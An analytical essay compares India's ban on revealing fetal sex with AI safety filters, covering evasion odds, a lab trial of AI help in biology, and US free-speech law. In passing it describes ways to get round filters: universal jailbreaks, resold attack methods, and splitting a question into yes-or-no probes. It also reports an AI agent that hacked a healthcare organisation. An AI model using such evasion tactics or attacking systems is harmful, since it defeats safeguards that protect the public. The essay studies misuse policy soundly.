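| Size of the forbidden answer | One bit, boy or girl | Anything from one line of code to a long procedure | AI, if the answer is long |
| Gatekeepers | Everyone who scans pregnancies, often for a fee | Software run by a few companies | AI |
| Records | A form the operator fills in, with nothing on what he said | The full text of each exchange, if the company keeps it | AI |
| People who want the answer | Many parents, most of them harmless | Probably a small share of users, some with good reasons | AI, probably |
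| What else the harm requires | An abortion, often with pills | Almost nothing for a fake nude, but materials, equipment and skill for a virus | AI, for some harms |
| Copying the tool | Someone has to build and sell each scanner | Free for open-weight models, blocked for hosted ones | Ultrasound, compared with open-weight models |

A filter has far more to recognise in pages of instructions for making a toxin than in a coded "boy" or "girl", but hackers sometimes need only a short answer. An expert who only wants to know which of 1,000 functions in a program contains a flaw can find out by asking the model ten yes-or-no questions.

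A classifier also cannot be bribed, whereas an Indian doctor might disclose a fetus's sex for 35,000 rupees. Each doctor decides separately whether to take that risk, so a couple can keep asking until one agrees, while every user of a hosted model faces much the same filter. This uniformity also means that a single failure can spread further. A corrupt doctor discloses only to the patients of one clinic, but anyone who knows a universal jailbreak can use it until the company blocks it for everyone.

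In Becker's terms, an Indian doctor who discloses fetal sex faces a large punishment (C) with a tiny probability (p). An AI company that stores its traffic can detect many of the people who trigger its filters, so p may be high, but often it only closes their accounts. Unless the police follow up, C is little more than the trouble of opening a new account.

Demand is harder to compare. Assuming two tests for every sex-selective abortion, Pew's estimate of the average abortion rate implies that perhaps one Indian pregnancy in 25 involved a test for sex selection. An operator who refuses couples seeking these tests therefore turns away a regular source of income. The share of AI users who want help with a weapon is unknown but must be far smaller.

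On these features alone, a good filter on a hosted model should stop a much larger share of misuse than India's ban does, though whether that is enough depends on the harm.

### Harms that add up and harms that happen once

Suppose people make N attempts to get a forbidden answer, and each has a probability p of getting through.

Expected number of successes = p × N

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

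The second formula assumes that the attempts are independent. The table applies both to 1,000 attempts.

| Share of attempts that get through | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

If people make 1,000 attempts to get a harmful answer, a filter that stops 99% of attempts will block about 990, but at least one will almost certainly succeed. Improving the filter from 90% to 99% cuts the number of successes by nine-tenths but hardly changes the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. To reduce that chance to 1%, the filter would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000.

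The first formula applies to missing girls. If India's ban prevents one in six sex-selective abortions, those girls are born whatever happens in the other five cases. A restriction that stopped one in six attempts to start an engineered pandemic would be close to useless, because if six groups could each start one, stopping one group would leave five that still could.

Much AI misuse resembles sex selection in that the total harm comes from many separate acts, so preventing some of them reduces it. A filter that prevents half of ransomware attacks spares many hospitals, and one that blocks most sexual images of real people spares most of the victims. The ultrasound comparison holds for harms like these, and the fact that some people still get round a filter is a weak objection to using one.

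The risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on N, the number of attempts. Very few people may ever try to make a weapon that could kill millions. If a filter lets 1% of attempts through, ten attempts leave about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, which is bad but much better than certainty. But one patient attacker with an automated tool can make 1,000 attempts alone.

Real attempts aren't independent either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a filter contains a gap, and that all 1,000 attackers would find it if it did. The expected number of successes is still ten, but the chance of at least one is only 1%, because either everyone succeeds or nobody does. For a given average success rate, shared weaknesses can therefore make the second formula overstate the chance of at least one success.

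AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks in the leading systems they tested, so the chance that a gap exists is much nearer 100% than 1%. The protection comes mainly from the time and skill it takes to find the gap. Attackers also learn from failed attempts and sell the methods that work, which raises the next person's chance of success. The company lowers that chance again with each repair.

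### What remains to be done after the answer

The formulas count a forbidden answer as the harm itself. That is nearly true of fetal sex, since parents who want to select for sex need only an abortion once they know it, but someone with instructions for making a virus still has to make it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with that work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks modelled the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one that makes cells glow green.

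Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

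The group without AI shows roughly what a perfect filter could achieve, since nobody in it could get any answer from a model. In this trial, such a filter would have made no measurable difference to how many people produced the virus. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If that is right, a perfect filter would prevent about 30% of successes. Their estimate has a wide range, from AI slightly hindering people to AI making success 2.6 times as likely. At the upper end, the filter would prevent about 62% of successes.

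The trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. The researchers had planned for 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished at all, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models they tested were from mid-2025 and are now well out of date.

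Still, the need for practical skill can change the earlier calculation a lot. Suppose 1,000 different people each have a 1% chance of getting an answer, and one in 20 of those who get it can carry it out. The chance of at least one success falls from near certainty to 39%. The filter is only partly responsible for the lower figure, and perhaps not at all if people can do as well using the internet, as they did in this trial.

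Hacking leaves a person much less to do once the model has answered. The AI agent that broke into an Argentine healthcare organisation found the flaw and exploited it with hardly any help. When a model can act on its own answer, it can carry out most of the crime itself, so the result of the laboratory trial is no reason to worry less about hacking.

### Whether a law can forbid an answer

In the United States, a law requiring AI developers to block certain answers could also fail in court under the First Amendment, depending on whether a model's answers count as protected speech. The amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from choosing its own filters.

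*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that nobody with free-speech rights is communicating when an AI model produces text. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer builds it to write about almost anything, including views the developer would reject, so its outputs don't necessarily express the developer's views. They aren't the user's speech either, because the user is asking for something they haven't already thought of. The Constitution still protects people's interest in reading the answers and in using AI as a tool for their own speech, but Salib thinks these protections are much weaker than those for speech itself.

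His main precedent is Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Supreme Court held that Mandel, as a foreigner abroad, had no First Amendment rights. That left only the listeners' interest, which the government could override with a legitimate reason.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues from Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda. If people have a right to read material from a foreign adversary, he reasons, they have a right to read a chatbot's answers, whatever their origin. He adds that companies make editorial choices, as newspapers do, when they select training data and design guardrails. This second argument would also protect a cautious company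 from a government that wanted it to loosen its filter.

The two lawyers read each other's precedents narrowly. Salib thinks Lamont was about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. Barthold calls Kleindienst "a wash", because the Court recognised the academics' interest in the professor's ideas but not a right to have him come and present them. Salib argues that Kleindienst wasn't only about immigration, citing a 1974 ruling that let California officials refuse journalists' requests to interview particular prisoners. But courts give governments unusual freedom in prisons as well as at borders, so neither Kleindienst nor the prison ruling is a reliable guide to what an ordinary person may read at home.

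By contrast, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are "inclined to say yes" to First Amendment protection for AI output, largely because of users' rights to listen and speak (*Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, The Volokh Conspiracy). Volokh (2024) notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that protection wouldn't make every answer lawful, because existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, would still apply.

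The disagreement matters least for the most dangerous answers. If AI output is fully protected speech, a law restricting its content would usually have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule. A ban on instructions for making nerve gas might pass. Salib accepts that some narrow rules might pass, but he is unsure even of those.

A compulsory safety margin would be much harder to defend. Salib wants regulators to be able to act on milder answers too, such as instructions for tear gas, because they suggest users could jailbreak the model into giving worse ones. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it blocks security questions it thinks are probably fine. A company can choose to do that, but a legislature that ordered it would be suppressing text it believed to be mostly harmless.

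Salib also argues that safety laws have to target outputs, because nobody understands a model's parameters well enough to write rules for them, and no rule about training data can guarantee a safe model. Later experiments weaken this argument for specialised biology, since filtering documents out of the training data greatly reduced small models' knowledge of the subject. But the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro support the argument, since the model remained good at hacking after Moonshot removed the security material.

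American courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat them as speech, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeals court could rule (*The Listener’s First Amendment*).

A Minnesota law may produce a clearer answer. Since August 2026 it has prohibited websites and software developers from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. xAI, which makes Grok, sued on free-speech grounds. A district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues. The one-sentence order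 gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it shows little about how the judges regard AI output.

A ban on telling parents a fetus's sex might be hard to defend in US courts too. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. Her treatment consisted only of talking, and the Court held that the law restricted her speech based on viewpoint (*The First Amendment in Therapy*). Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder to defend laws on medical practice as regulation of professional speech. A disclosure ban might fare better than Colorado's law because a fetus's sex is a fact, not a viewpoint, but it would still forbid doctors to tell patients something true that they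 want to know. South Korea's Constitutional Court gave weight to parents' access to that information when it first ruled against the country's ban.

Restrictions on releasing a model may be legally safer than restrictions on its answers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect courts to let the government require approval before a model is released, even if its outputs are protected. The main obstacles they see are that Congress would have to authorise the scheme and that agencies may work too slowly for AI. If they are right, American law pushes governments towards withholding a whole model, including its harmless answers, because courts could uphold that restriction while striking down a rule against one kind of answer.

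### How far the ultrasound evidence carries over

The ultrasound record is useful mainly because it includes outcomes. Tests of AI filters count jailbreaks and blocked requests, but they don't show whether fewer people were harmed. For disclosure bans, researchers have decades of birth records, though even these give only a rough estimate of the effect. AI companies usually change a filter for everyone at once, as South Korea did with its ban, so there is no comparison group. If a company first applied a new filter to randomly chosen accounts, it could at least measure how many honest users the filter drove away, though not how many crimes the filter prevented elsewhere.

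The record also includes several years of adaptation by people with money at stake, which a week-long contest can't reproduce. Illegal sellers found new places to work, and honest doctors got more paperwork. AI restrictions have run into similar problems. Attackers have used open models and resold accounts, and biologists have had ordinary questions refused. Someone who knew the Indian history could have predicted both problems, but so could someone who knew about the illegal drug trade.

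The best argument against the comparison is that parents evade India's ban in a way that doesn't work on a classifier. The person who performs the scan can earn a month's wages by privately telling them the sex of the fetus. An AI company may have a commercial reason to loosen its filter for all its customers, but a customer can't bribe the filter itself. The share of parents who evade the ban is therefore a poor estimate of the share of attackers who will evade a filter. The birth estimates are also too uncertain to provide a useful number.

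Other comparisons might suit AI better. For example, many colour photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes. This is also an output restriction, but it is enforced by a machine rather than by a person the customer can bribe. Someone who started from that example would probably trust filters more than someone who started from ultrasound.

South Korea's recovery is particularly hard to apply to AI. Its sex ratio returned to normal as ordinary families stopped insisting on sons, and after that it hardly mattered whether doctors kept quiet. A similar change in attitudes might reduce demand for fake nude images, which also comes from fairly ordinary people. It would do much less to prevent mass murder, because almost everyone already condemns it and the danger comes from the few who don't.
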